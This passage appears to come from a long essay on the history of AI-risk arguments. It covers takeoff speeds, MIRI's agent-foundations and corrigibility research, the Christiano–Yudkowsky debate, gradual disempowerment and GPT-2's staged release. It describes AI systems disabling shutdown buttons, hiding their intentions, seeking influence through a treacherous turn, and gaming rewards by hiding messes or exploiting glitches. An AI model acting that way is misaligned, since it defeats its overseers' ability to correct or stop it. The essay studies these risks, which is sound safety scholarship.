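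Fast but continuous progress could also make the stage too short to be of much use. On the curve that becomes infinite at year 2, a machine goes from twice its starting intelligence to a hundred times in under twelve months, and its makers would have to catch a deception, understand it and fix the cause in that time. Readers who discussed Adamczewski's analysis doubted that more time would necessarily be enough. One pointed out that developers may notice a fault in a weak system, fail to fix it and keep using the system because it is still useful. Another described years or even decades of worsening accidents, in which some countries ban the research and others speed it up in the hope that smarter systems will help solve the problem, until one accident is too large to recover from. That reader was fairly confident that a takeoff lasting two hundred years would be slow enough, but less confident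 the shorter the takeoff.

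## What research did that expectation call for?

If people get only one chance to make superintelligence safe, they can't work by trial and error. Before 2016, researchers had nothing close to such a machine to examine, and nobody knew whether the first one would be a hand-written program, a neural network or something else. A small group, most of them at or connected with the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), concluded that useful results had to hold for any very capable agent, whatever its design. So between about 2000 and 2016 they worked mainly on philosophy and mathematics.

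### Friendly AI

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, compared the task to planning a toll bridge. A cautious accountant assumes that half as many drivers as expected will pay, while a cautious engineer assumes that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. Yudkowsky wanted designers to be cautious in the engineer's way. They should assume that a machine reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours, can rewrite its own goals, and could probably hide hostile thoughts if it had any. They should also assume that its programmers have made basic philosophical mistakes.

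A Friendly AI had to stay benevolent no matter how intelligent it became, so Yudkowsky ruled out any method that works only while the machine is weak or ignorant. He divided the problem into content (which decisions are right), acquisition (how the machine learns this) and structure (why it would want to learn it). He thought structure was the part unique to Friendly AI. Programmers would almost certainly get some of the content wrong, but a machine that wanted to learn could recover from their errors.

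In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that such a machine should predict what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. He would choose box B if he knew, so giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. The machine would act where people's predicted wishes agreed. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 percent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

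Yudkowsky proposed this roundabout procedure to avoid permanent mistakes. Someone who writes ten commandments into a machine that resists changes can't add an eleventh later. He therefore meant the procedure only as a starting point. The machine would work out what sort of program people would want, then replace itself with that program or shut down. He declared the essay obsolete after two days because he had confused this starting point with a description of a pleasant world to live in.

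Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found the proposal clearer than the institute's earlier guidelines but objected that it dealt too little with politics before the singularity. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two other problems, that the proposal would be very hard to program and that human values might not converge. Yudkowsky had allowed for the second by proposing that the young AI leave the question open, call a programmer or shut down if people's predicted wishes were too chaotic. But this requires a machine that lets people intervene, and building one is itself a hard problem.

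### Agent foundations

In December 2014 MIRI published a research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which it later renamed *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an idealised rational agent should reason, decide and accept correction. In the revised version, Soares and Fallenstein explained that most practical work couldn't start without working designs, so they would study problems that "almost any sufficiently advanced AI system" would face. They also left out work that early intelligent machines could safely do, such as improving their own vision, which even a machine with bad goals has reason to do. People can't trust such a machine to find out how to make machines accept correction.

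One of Soares and Fallenstein's topics was decision theory. Suppose a program plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with nothing. Under standard causal reasoning, each program treats the other's move as fixed, so defecting always scores one point more. Both therefore defect and get 1 point, although they were bound to make the same move and could have had 2 each by cooperating. The researchers wanted a theory that accounts for this logical link, but they did not know how to define the link when the other program is written in a different programming language or makes the same move only 98 percent of the time.

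Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Ordinary probability theory lets a reasoner be unsure which machine is inside a box, but it assumes that a reasoner who knows the machine also knows where a ball dropped into the top will come out. Real reasoners can't do this; a programmer, for example, can read every line of a program and still not know what it will print.

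The programme's best-known result, *Logical Induction* (2016), deals with this problem. Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI treated probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 percent. Their criterion for good reasoning is that no trader with a reasonably fast method of calculation can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. They proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion. For example, it learns to give each possible value of a distant digit of pi a probability of about one in ten if no fast method can do better. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

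Soares and Fallenstein also asked how a machine could safely redesign itself. It can't check every decision of a smarter successor in advance, because if it could work them all out, the successor wouldn't be smarter. It might instead reason that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor thinks the same way, so the successor's reasoning must be sound too. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument, because a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A machine that relies on formal proof therefore can't prove that a successor using the same system is sound. Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions in simplified models. The problem is most pressing if a machine rewrites itself many times without people testing each version.

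### The shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, despite the reasons agents usually have to resist. They studied an off button, the crudest kind of correction, as a toy model and did not expect their solution to be used in real machines. Their agent maximises expected utility, which means it gives each outcome a number, weights the numbers by probability and takes the action with the highest total. The agent acts once, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent acts again.

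Suppose normal work is worth 10 to the agent and there is an even chance that the programmers will press the button. Let s be the value the agent gets from shutting down after a press. Disabling the button or making sure someone presses it lowers the agent's total by 1. If the agent leaves the button alone, it can expect 5 + s/2. If it disables the button, it gets 9. If it makes sure someone presses it, it gets s − 1.

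| Value of shutdown (s) | Leave the button alone | Disable the button | Cause a press | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 | −1 | disable it |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | leave it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 9 | 19 | cause a press |

In the first row, the agent disables the button because it gets more from working, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. In the last row, it has an incentive to get switched off. This is also dangerous, because if it can't reach the button itself, it may do harm on purpose so that the programmers press it.

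Setting the two values equal works in this example, with some room for error. The agent leaves the button alone for any s between 8 and 12. But if tampering lowers the agent's utility by only 0.1, the range shrinks to between 9.8 and 10.2, and a more capable agent would presumably find tampering easier. The value of continuing also changes over time. It would rise, for example, if the agent won the lottery.

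Penalties for deception or tampering do not remove an agent's incentive to do either. Soares and colleagues expected an intelligent agent to look for ways of influencing its programmers that the penalties did not cover. They compared adding such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread, instead of fixing the toaster's design.

They examined a more promising method called utility indifference, based on work by Stuart Armstrong at the Future of Humanity Institute. It keeps the two values equal by adding a correction whenever someone presses the button. With U_N for the utility of normal work, U_S for the utility of shutdown and a for the agent's first action, the agent receives:

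- without a press: U_N
- after a press: U_S + E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

E[...] stands for an expected value. On average, the last term cancels the shutdown utility, and the middle term adds the utility the agent would have expected without a press. Every action a therefore has an expected utility of E[U_N | no press, a]. The agent shuts down when told to, and it won't give up any utility merely to make a press more or less likely. But it plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which causes two failures.

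Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value without a press is 10, and the correction gives the agent 10 on tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which doesn't change the odds of tails but means the correction fully compensates the agent for it.

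The other failure concerns machines that the agent builds. Suppose it writes software for heavy construction machinery, and making the machinery stop on command lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.9. If the machines kept running after the shutdown button was pressed, the result would be a disaster, worth −1,000 under U_S. But the correction offsets any such loss, however large. Here it adds 1,010, which brings the total back to 10, so the agent leaves the feature out.

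Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the coin problem. The machinery problem looked harder because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also couldn't say exactly what "shut down" should mean. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it stopped its machinery at once, but dismantling the building could keep it running for days.

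Later work has narrowed the problem without solving it. *Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which utility indifference leads to a weak form of obedience to shutdown instructions. One condition is that the agent's earlier actions haven't left it unable to obey, as they would if it had built helpers it can't control. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends an agent that wants to be shut down, because it would switch itself off if it escaped control. The paper also argues that the danger of manipulation is not so serious. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks to shut itself down won't do much useful work, and calls corrigibility an open problem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule that an agent must never cause a shutdown request, since we may want it to encourage one when its actions would lead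 to catastrophe.

### Theory before machines

Most of this mathematics was far from anything an engineer could build. Nobody knew how to make a powerful agent that maximised a utility function the programmers had chosen, let alone one with two functions joined by an exact correction. Soares and colleagues thought it quite likely that corrigible reasoning would eventually be described in a way that looked nothing like theirs. In an online discussion, *MIRI's technical research agenda*, one reader doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced machines existed. The reader thought safety and capability had to develop together, and had found even a primitive prototype immensely valuable for thinking about safety.

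Soares and Fallenstein answered that people were still confused about basic concepts, and used the history of chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because a position does not determine the next move the way one step of a calculation determines the next. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search all of it, but programmers who understood the tree knew what their shortcuts were meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked such a description, and that without one people would have to judge the safety of real systems by intuition. They admitted that the work, like any work done in advance, might turn out to be irrelevant.

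The chess analogy is weaker for human wishes than for reasoning, because chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning. But Soares and Fallenstein were right to warn that developers might build very capable systems from methods that work for reasons nobody quite understands. Developers later built capable language models without a settled decision theory or a practical theory of logical uncertainty. This shows that such theories are not needed to make a capable system, but it doesn't show whether they are needed to make a safe one.

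### The first agendas for machine learning

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Many leading AI researchers signed it. The accompanying list of research priorities, by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covered driverless cars and autonomous weapons as well as a possible superintelligence, and did not assume any particular kind of system. Its technical questions were whether engineers had built a system correctly, whether they had built the right system, whether it was secure against attack, and whether people could still correct it once it was running.

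*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, started from the machine learning of its day, especially agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. Its main example was a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that makes cleaning faster, or hide a mess from its own sensors to earn its reward. It might do work that people have no time to check, try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or apply habits learned in an office to a factory floor. Amodei and his colleagues thought researchers could discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios. Researchers could also study these accidents in weak systems and correct their own mistakes, so the agenda did not depend on there being only one chance.

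MIRI's own agenda for machine learning, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), came out a few weeks later. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2016), the slides for a talk about the agenda, assumed that future AI might be substantially similar to existing machine learning, and that AI with general human abilities might arrive soon. The agenda still kept much of the older standard. A method had to work on systems far more capable than any that existed, and it could not depend on the system failing to discover some fact or strategy. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period.

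MIRI's new agenda had eight topics, including how to teach a system to notice when its training examples leave a question open. It illustrated this with a well-known parable about an army network that learned to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. A better system would notice that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and ask. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, gave the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether the cat counts as food. The robot could ask, or it could treat anything doubtful as inedible. MIRI planned to spend about half its time on the new agenda and half on agent foundations.

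The two 2016 agendas overlapped a good deal but differed over how much people can learn from weak systems. Amodei and his coauthors chose problems that researchers could already test. Taylor and colleagues worried that greater ability could make a system behave worse. A program rewarded for its score in a video game may play as intended until it is capable enough to find a glitch that gives more points, so good results from a weaker version may not carry over to a stronger one.

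One of MIRI's eight topics, imitating humans, came fairly close to what developers later did with language models. MIRI thought a system that did only what a trusted, informed person would do might fail in milder ways, but that strict imitation probably couldn't be made efficient. Pre-training on human writing is a much looser kind of imitation, and developers got it to work at a very large scale.

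## Why did researchers begin to doubt a sudden jump?

Bostrom's conclusion that people get only one chance depends on AI going from harmless to unstoppable in a short time. Between about 2016 and 2021, many researchers who shared his worry stopped relying on this assumption. Burden and colleagues connect the new scrutiny with deep learning, the training of large neural networks, which after 2012 gave people a clearer picture of what advanced AI could look like. But many of the arguments came from economics and the history of technology, and language models had little to do with the change at first.

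### A large change without a single machine

Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" still referred to an equally large change, but it did not require a superintelligence. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described three kinds of AI that would probably qualify. The first could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition as large as the industrial revolution. The second could do the tasks that make up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. The third is a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives such a transition. A superintelligence would very likely qualify, but so might a system that can read papers, form hypotheses and design experiments and do little else.

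Karnofsky wanted a broad term partly because narrower systems might bring different benefits and dangers. The breadth also affected his forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within twenty years, which relied on there being many routes to it. He admitted that the evidence was thin. He put little weight on expert surveys, because most respondents seemed to answer without much thought, and relied more on long conversations with three friends who were junior researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which came out soon afterwards.

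Karnofsky's definition let people take AI seriously without first deciding whether there would be a sudden jump. It also drew attention to what might happen on the way to a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that the agricultural revolution began with the domestication of plants and the industrial revolution with steam power, technologies whose effects were at first much more limited. They think limited but important forms of AI may similarly come before the radical kind.

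### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, argued against a sudden jump in *Takeoff Speeds*, a February 2018 essay on his blog. He expected a "slow takeoff", which he defined as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3 percent a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. If growth then ran at 6, 12, 25, 50 and 100 percent in successive years, output would rise 2.2-fold in the four years before the year in which it doubled. This would count as a slow takeoff, even though the economy would go from near-normal growth to doubling annually in five years. If growth instead stayed at 3 percent until the year in which output doubled, output would rise only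 13 percent in the four years before, and the takeoff would be fast.

Christiano expected weaker AI systems to transform the world before anyone built a superintelligence, so that by then "everything is already going crazy". "Slow" is therefore a misleading word for the takeoff he had in mind. As he understood them, people who believed in a fast takeoff imagined a world much like that of 2018, except that one project was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

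In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano (2018) argued that a somewhat worse version of something is easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as big an impact. He therefore expected somebody to build the worse version first and change the world with it. If this is right, the first superintelligence will have rivals not far behind it, and a machine that could easily have taken over the world of 2018 may be unable to take over a world that already contains those rivals.

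He answered most of the arguments for a jump by saying that a worse version would come first. An AI that improved itself slowly would come before one that did so quickly, and if scaling up a trained model produced a large gain, somebody would already have trained a worse model. He asked people who expected one missing insight to make all the difference why there should be such an insight.

The argument for a sudden jump that Christiano took most seriously was the comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains resemble ours but who have no science or industry. If the second-best AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and the best would come as a shock. Christiano thought the analogy was weak because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and the ability to do science was almost a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system useful, so he expected a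 system just below human level to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, examined this answer in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. The answer depends on whether some simple change would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and on whether people will keep finding all the comparably simple improvements to AI. A reader pointed out that if no simple change would have helped the chimpanzees, there must have been a fairly sharp threshold between them and us, and people who train larger and larger neural networks should expect to cross a similar one.

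Readers of the forum where Christiano posted his summary later credited it with changing many people's minds. He remained uncertain, and later put the chance of a fast takeoff, by his own test, at about 30 percent.

### How often has technology jumped?

Christiano thought history supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. AI Impacts, a small research group led by Katja Grace, had been collecting evidence on the question for several years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of earlier progress. The researchers took a quantity such as the longest bridge span, fitted a trend to past records, and calculated how many years that trend would have taken to produce the gain a new record made at once. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large. They called a jump robust if it clearly departed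 from the earlier trend.

The group collected 21 case studies covering 38 trends. Twenty of the trends had at least one substantial jump, and fifteen had a large one. There were 88 substantial jumps in total, 39 of them large, but far fewer were robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that clearly added more to some measure than another century of the old trend would have, and five events with robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years.

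The speed at which a military payload could cross the Atlantic jumped six times, by AI Impacts' measure:

| Year | Means of crossing | Speed in knots | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | the ship Oregon | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | bomber from the First World War, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor aircraft | 174 | 19 |
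| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation aircraft | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 intercontinental missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

The measure compares each gain with the pace of progress before it. Columbus's ships, at less than six knots, score almost three times as high as a missile more than a thousand times as fast, because progress before them had been so slow. A high score therefore means that a record would have surprised someone following the trend, but it doesn't show how much difference the record made.

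These figures also overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts mostly studied technologies that someone had suggested as possible jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* lists 50 technologies, 12 of which seem to have had a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 passed AI Impacts' stricter tests, 4 of the 50, or 8 percent, would have had a large and robust discontinuity. The essay gives this as a rough guess that may be too high. Even so, a chance of a few percent is too large to ignore if the result could be human extinction.

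*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* identifies two causes of these exceptions, a physical threshold and a lack of effort. Early guns were worse than crossbows in most ways and improved gradually. Aircraft improved abruptly, partly because few people had worked on them and partly because there isn't much between gliding and powered flight. An atomic bomb doesn't work at all until its makers have solved many problems together, however many people are trying. AI attracts an enormous amount of effort, so a jump would probably need a threshold in the nature of intelligence itself. Christiano and his critics disagree about whether such a threshold exists.

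In AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Grace had gone through the arguments for such a threshold at the same time as Christiano, and she found none of them very compelling. But many people who had thought about the question still considered a sudden local takeoff quite possible, so she suspected she was missing something.

### Services, and a gradual loss of control

Eric Drexler, an engineer at the Future of Humanity Institute who was known for his work on nanotechnology, challenged the idea that advanced AI would be a single agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) he described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a limited task. One might translate a document, another design a circuit and a third test a program, each with limited time and computing power. AI research also consists of such tasks, so services could gradually take it over.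 Advances in AI could then speed up further advances across a whole industry, without any one system rewriting its own code.

Together, Drexler's services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could do, including developing new services when needed. None of them would need a long-term goal or a reason to seek power. He kept superhuman ability and the feedback loop but removed the agent, which also removed much of the argument from instrumental convergence. His picture is less reassuring if people find a single agent more convenient than many separate services, or if they combine services into something that acts like an agent. Rapid progress in the services would also leave society little time to adapt.

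Christiano thought alignment could fail without a sudden takeover. His essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) describes two ways people could lose control to large numbers of AI systems. In the first, developers can only train a system toward results they can measure. It is easier to measure whether a system has persuaded people than whether it has helped them learn what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. As AI gets better at pursuing the measurable goals, companies and governments increasingly follow them too. The figures keep improving, but people understand less and less of what is happening, and eventually they can no longer change its direction.

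The other half of the essay is closer to Bostrom's account. Training might accidentally produce systems that seek influence, because such systems do well in training by appearing helpful. People then put these systems to work throughout the economy. During a war or another crisis, many of them might stop cooperating at about the same time, and people would depend on them too much to recover. This is a treacherous turn by many systems of ordinary ability for their time, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in any system's ability.

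### Scrutiny of the old arguments and the new

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned the classic arguments about AI risk in a 2018 talk called *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*. He explained his doubts in a long interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He thought the arguments relied too much on toy examples and abstract concepts, such as "optimisation power". They also tended to assume what he called a "brain in a box", a single system that suddenly becomes far more capable than anything around it.

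Garfinkel found it at least as plausible that AI would take over human tasks a few at a time, as it had with chess and then with recognising some kinds of images. Each system might also gradually become broader and more independent. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it would be much better than people at most tasks, and many other highly capable systems would exist. People would also have seen smaller failures of the same kind by then. Garfinkel compared this with climate change, which governments have handled badly but would have handled worse if the climate had changed overnight.

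Garfinkel also disputed a common argument for instrumental convergence, that most possible goals would make an AI seek power, so the AI we build probably will too. Most possible arrangements of an aircraft's windows leave at least one open, but airliners fly with them all closed. We can't predict a design by counting the possibilities, because engineers choose among them. The argument therefore also has to show what training tends to produce. Garfinkel's objection removes one reason to expect dangerous goals, but it doesn't show that training will produce safe ones.

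Garfinkel found some of the newer arguments more plausible than Bostrom's, but much of the case consisted of a few recent blog posts, and he wouldn't have felt comfortable asking people to donate millions or change careers on that basis. He still wanted more people to work on AI safety because it was neglected and might do a great deal of good.

Adamczewski, in his 2019 analysis of how the arguments had shifted, compared them by what they kept of Bostrom's original case:

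| Argument | Source of the danger | Depends on a jump? | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | failure of alignment | yes | existential catastrophe is likely |
| Christiano and Grace | failure of alignment | no | human values lose their influence; they leave open whether this is an existential risk |
| Misuse | people who use AI to do harm | no | harm, rarely on an existential scale |
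| Conflict | AI makes war between great powers more likely | no | harm, rarely on an existential scale |
| Competition | pressure to give up other values in order to win | no | harm, rarely on an existential scale |

A newsletter summary of his analysis noted that the first two rows depend on different gaps. A decisive strategic advantage depends on the gap between the strongest AI and the next strongest, while Christiano's gradual loss of control depends on the gap between AI systems and people, which can become enormous even if no AI is far ahead of the others.

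Adamczewski could not tell which arguments had motivated people. One reader thought that many of those who prepared for a sudden jump had never considered it likely, only likely enough to matter. Another doubted that opinions had changed as much as they seemed to. Some people in 2010 surely feared mainly that bad actors would use AI, this reader argued, but the community concerned with AI risk had only recently begun to include them.

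The philosopher Will MacAskill said that many of the most prominent people no longer relied on Bostrom's arguments, and that the newer arguments started from different assumptions. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that the old and new arguments share much more than their conclusion. If they shared only that, the essay says, it would be worrying, because it would suggest that people were still almost as confused about basic questions as they had been a decade earlier. Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that progress would be extremely fast once AI reached human level, but they disagreed about the period before that. On this reading, researchers lost confidence in one premise and kept most of the others.

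In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organisations that worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The survey described five scenarios: a takeover by a superintelligence, the two halves of *What Failure Looks Like*, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. It asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely it was that each scenario, or some other one, was responsible. They disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. The survey did not measure how likely a catastrophe is, but it showed that people who worked on these risks did not generally agree on Bostrom's scenario.

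### Yudkowsky's defence of abrupt change

Yudkowsky had not changed his mind. In September 2021 he discussed *Takeoff Speeds* with Christiano in an online chat, first going through passages of the essay one by one. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come before a very powerful one, but he rejected the inference that a slightly worse design would have only a slightly smaller effect. An hour before physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear chain reaction, he argued, their uranium pile could very nearly sustain one but produced no useful power. Chimpanzees' brains share most of the human brain's design, but chimpanzees cannot travel even a tenth of the way to the moon. He also pointed to the program AlphaGo, which contained few new ideas but still broke the trend in computer Go.

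He gave deception as another example. An AI that could hide 95 percent of what its actions mean would probably not act, because its makers would catch it, but one that could hide everything would act at once. A small gain in ability would then cause a treacherous turn.

Yudkowsky also doubted that weaker AI would affect the economy as much as Christiano expected. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if the vaccine then has to wait for regulators, and governments can keep an AI off the road even if it can drive a car. He mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He didn't think a gradual takeoff would frighten people into sensible measures either, since governments had responded slowly to Covid.

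These examples show that smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky also chose them because they fit. Christiano thought that rapid, unpredictable leaps account for only a small share of technological progress. Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smoothness as the default without stating how he expected better designs to relate to larger effects. Neither could settle the matter from past cases because they disagreed about which ones AI resembles.

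### Continuous progress that is too fast to correct

Smooth progress in AI might also fail Christiano's economic test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives the example of an AI that can replace human workers completely, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays constant while AI output grows tenfold every year. Once AI output reaches an eighth of human output, total output doubles within a year, after rising only 12.5 percent over the previous four years. This is a fast takeoff by Christiano's test, even though AI output grows at a constant rate throughout. In this simple model, any steady growth in AI output above roughly threefold a year gives the same result.

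Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the speed of a continuous takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. AI far beyond human ability would follow within another year. The blog compares this takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

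Garfinkel's hope that people would learn from early failures depends on how long the takeoff lasts. Governments often take longer than four years to pass a law and put it into effect. Davidson thought there was about a 15 percent chance that the first stage would take less than a year, even without a discontinuity.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

Later writers developed Christiano's idea that people could lose control slowly. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguished decisive from accumulative risks. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario, AI spreads manipulation, makes computer systems less secure, extends surveillance, destabilises the economy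 and erodes rights and trust. A society might cope with any one of these, but each makes the others worse.

Kasirzadeh's argument makes existing harms relevant to existential risk. The step from a badly weakened society to permanent collapse is hard to justify. Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and epidemics, so the argument also needs a reason why AI would weaken their ability to recover.

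*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to serve people. For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies can neglect its citizens more easily than one that depends on taxing their wages.

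Kulveit and his colleagues argue that people could lose control of society without any AI planning to seize power. A company might replace its staff with AI because its competitors have done so, and a government might hand decisions to AI because rival states decide faster. These changes also reinforce each other. People would normally ask the state to restrain the economy, but as AI companies grow richer they gain more influence over the state, and AI-generated media affects what voters want. Eventually, people might be unable to get even the resources they need to live.

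One objection is that owners of AI systems that really pursue their interests could ask those systems for advice, see the danger and act together to prevent it. Good alignment would make this easier, but it would not remove the competition that makes each owner reluctant to stop first. People have sometimes limited competition by law or treaty, as with child labour and some kinds of weapons, but they did so while states still needed their work and cooperation.

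## How did generative models become the centre of concern?

In 2019, Drexler and Christiano described how people could gradually lose control of AI, but neither tied his argument to a particular kind of program. Over the next four years, language models became the obvious candidate. They improved steadily enough for people to forecast part of their progress, and from late 2022 anybody could try one.

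### GPT-2 and the decision to withhold it

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory that wanted to build AI with general human abilities, announced a language model called GPT-2. It had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and had learned to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. It could often continue an opening in the same style for a page or more. It could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, although nobody had trained it for these tasks and specialised systems did them better. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) reported that only about half the samples were reasonable even on familiar topics such as Brexit, and that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

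OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth of the size of the full model, and withheld the full model, its training code and its data. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse and spam. The announcement did not suggest that GPT-2 might pursue aims of its own. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. Its staff knew other groups could build the same thing, but they wanted to give researchers time to discuss what to publish.

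OpenAI was also thinking about much more capable systems. Jack Clark, its policy director, said that anyone who succeeded in building artificial general intelligence would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). AI had no such examples, so OpenAI would have to create some.

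In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions and studying the effects after each. A version with 355 million weights came out that month and one with 774 million in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University had also found that 72 percent of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had helped select the GPT-2 samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign presumably would.

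OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, as Synced (2019) reported. The three largest versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 on Cornell's ten-point credibility scale. The full model's output was therefore only slightly more credible than that of the next largest version, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. Another partner, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every case.

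Machine-written text turned out to be hard to detect reliably. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 percent of GPT-2's text, but even that rate is too low when machine-written text is rare. Suppose that one article in a hundred comes from a machine and that the detector classifies about 95 percent of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 articles, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also 495 written by people, so about five out of six flagged articles are human work. OpenAI thought a usable detector would have to be right at least 99.9 percent of the time.

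Some people dismissed the affair as a publicity stunt. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated GPT-2 as a recent graduate, told MIT Technology Review that withholding it did more to slow research on countermeasures than to stop copying, because the best tool for recognising a model's text was the model itself. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release had achieved little because GPT-2 was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether the delay helped, since GPT-2 may not have been good enough for anyone to bother misusing it.

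### A law for prediction errors

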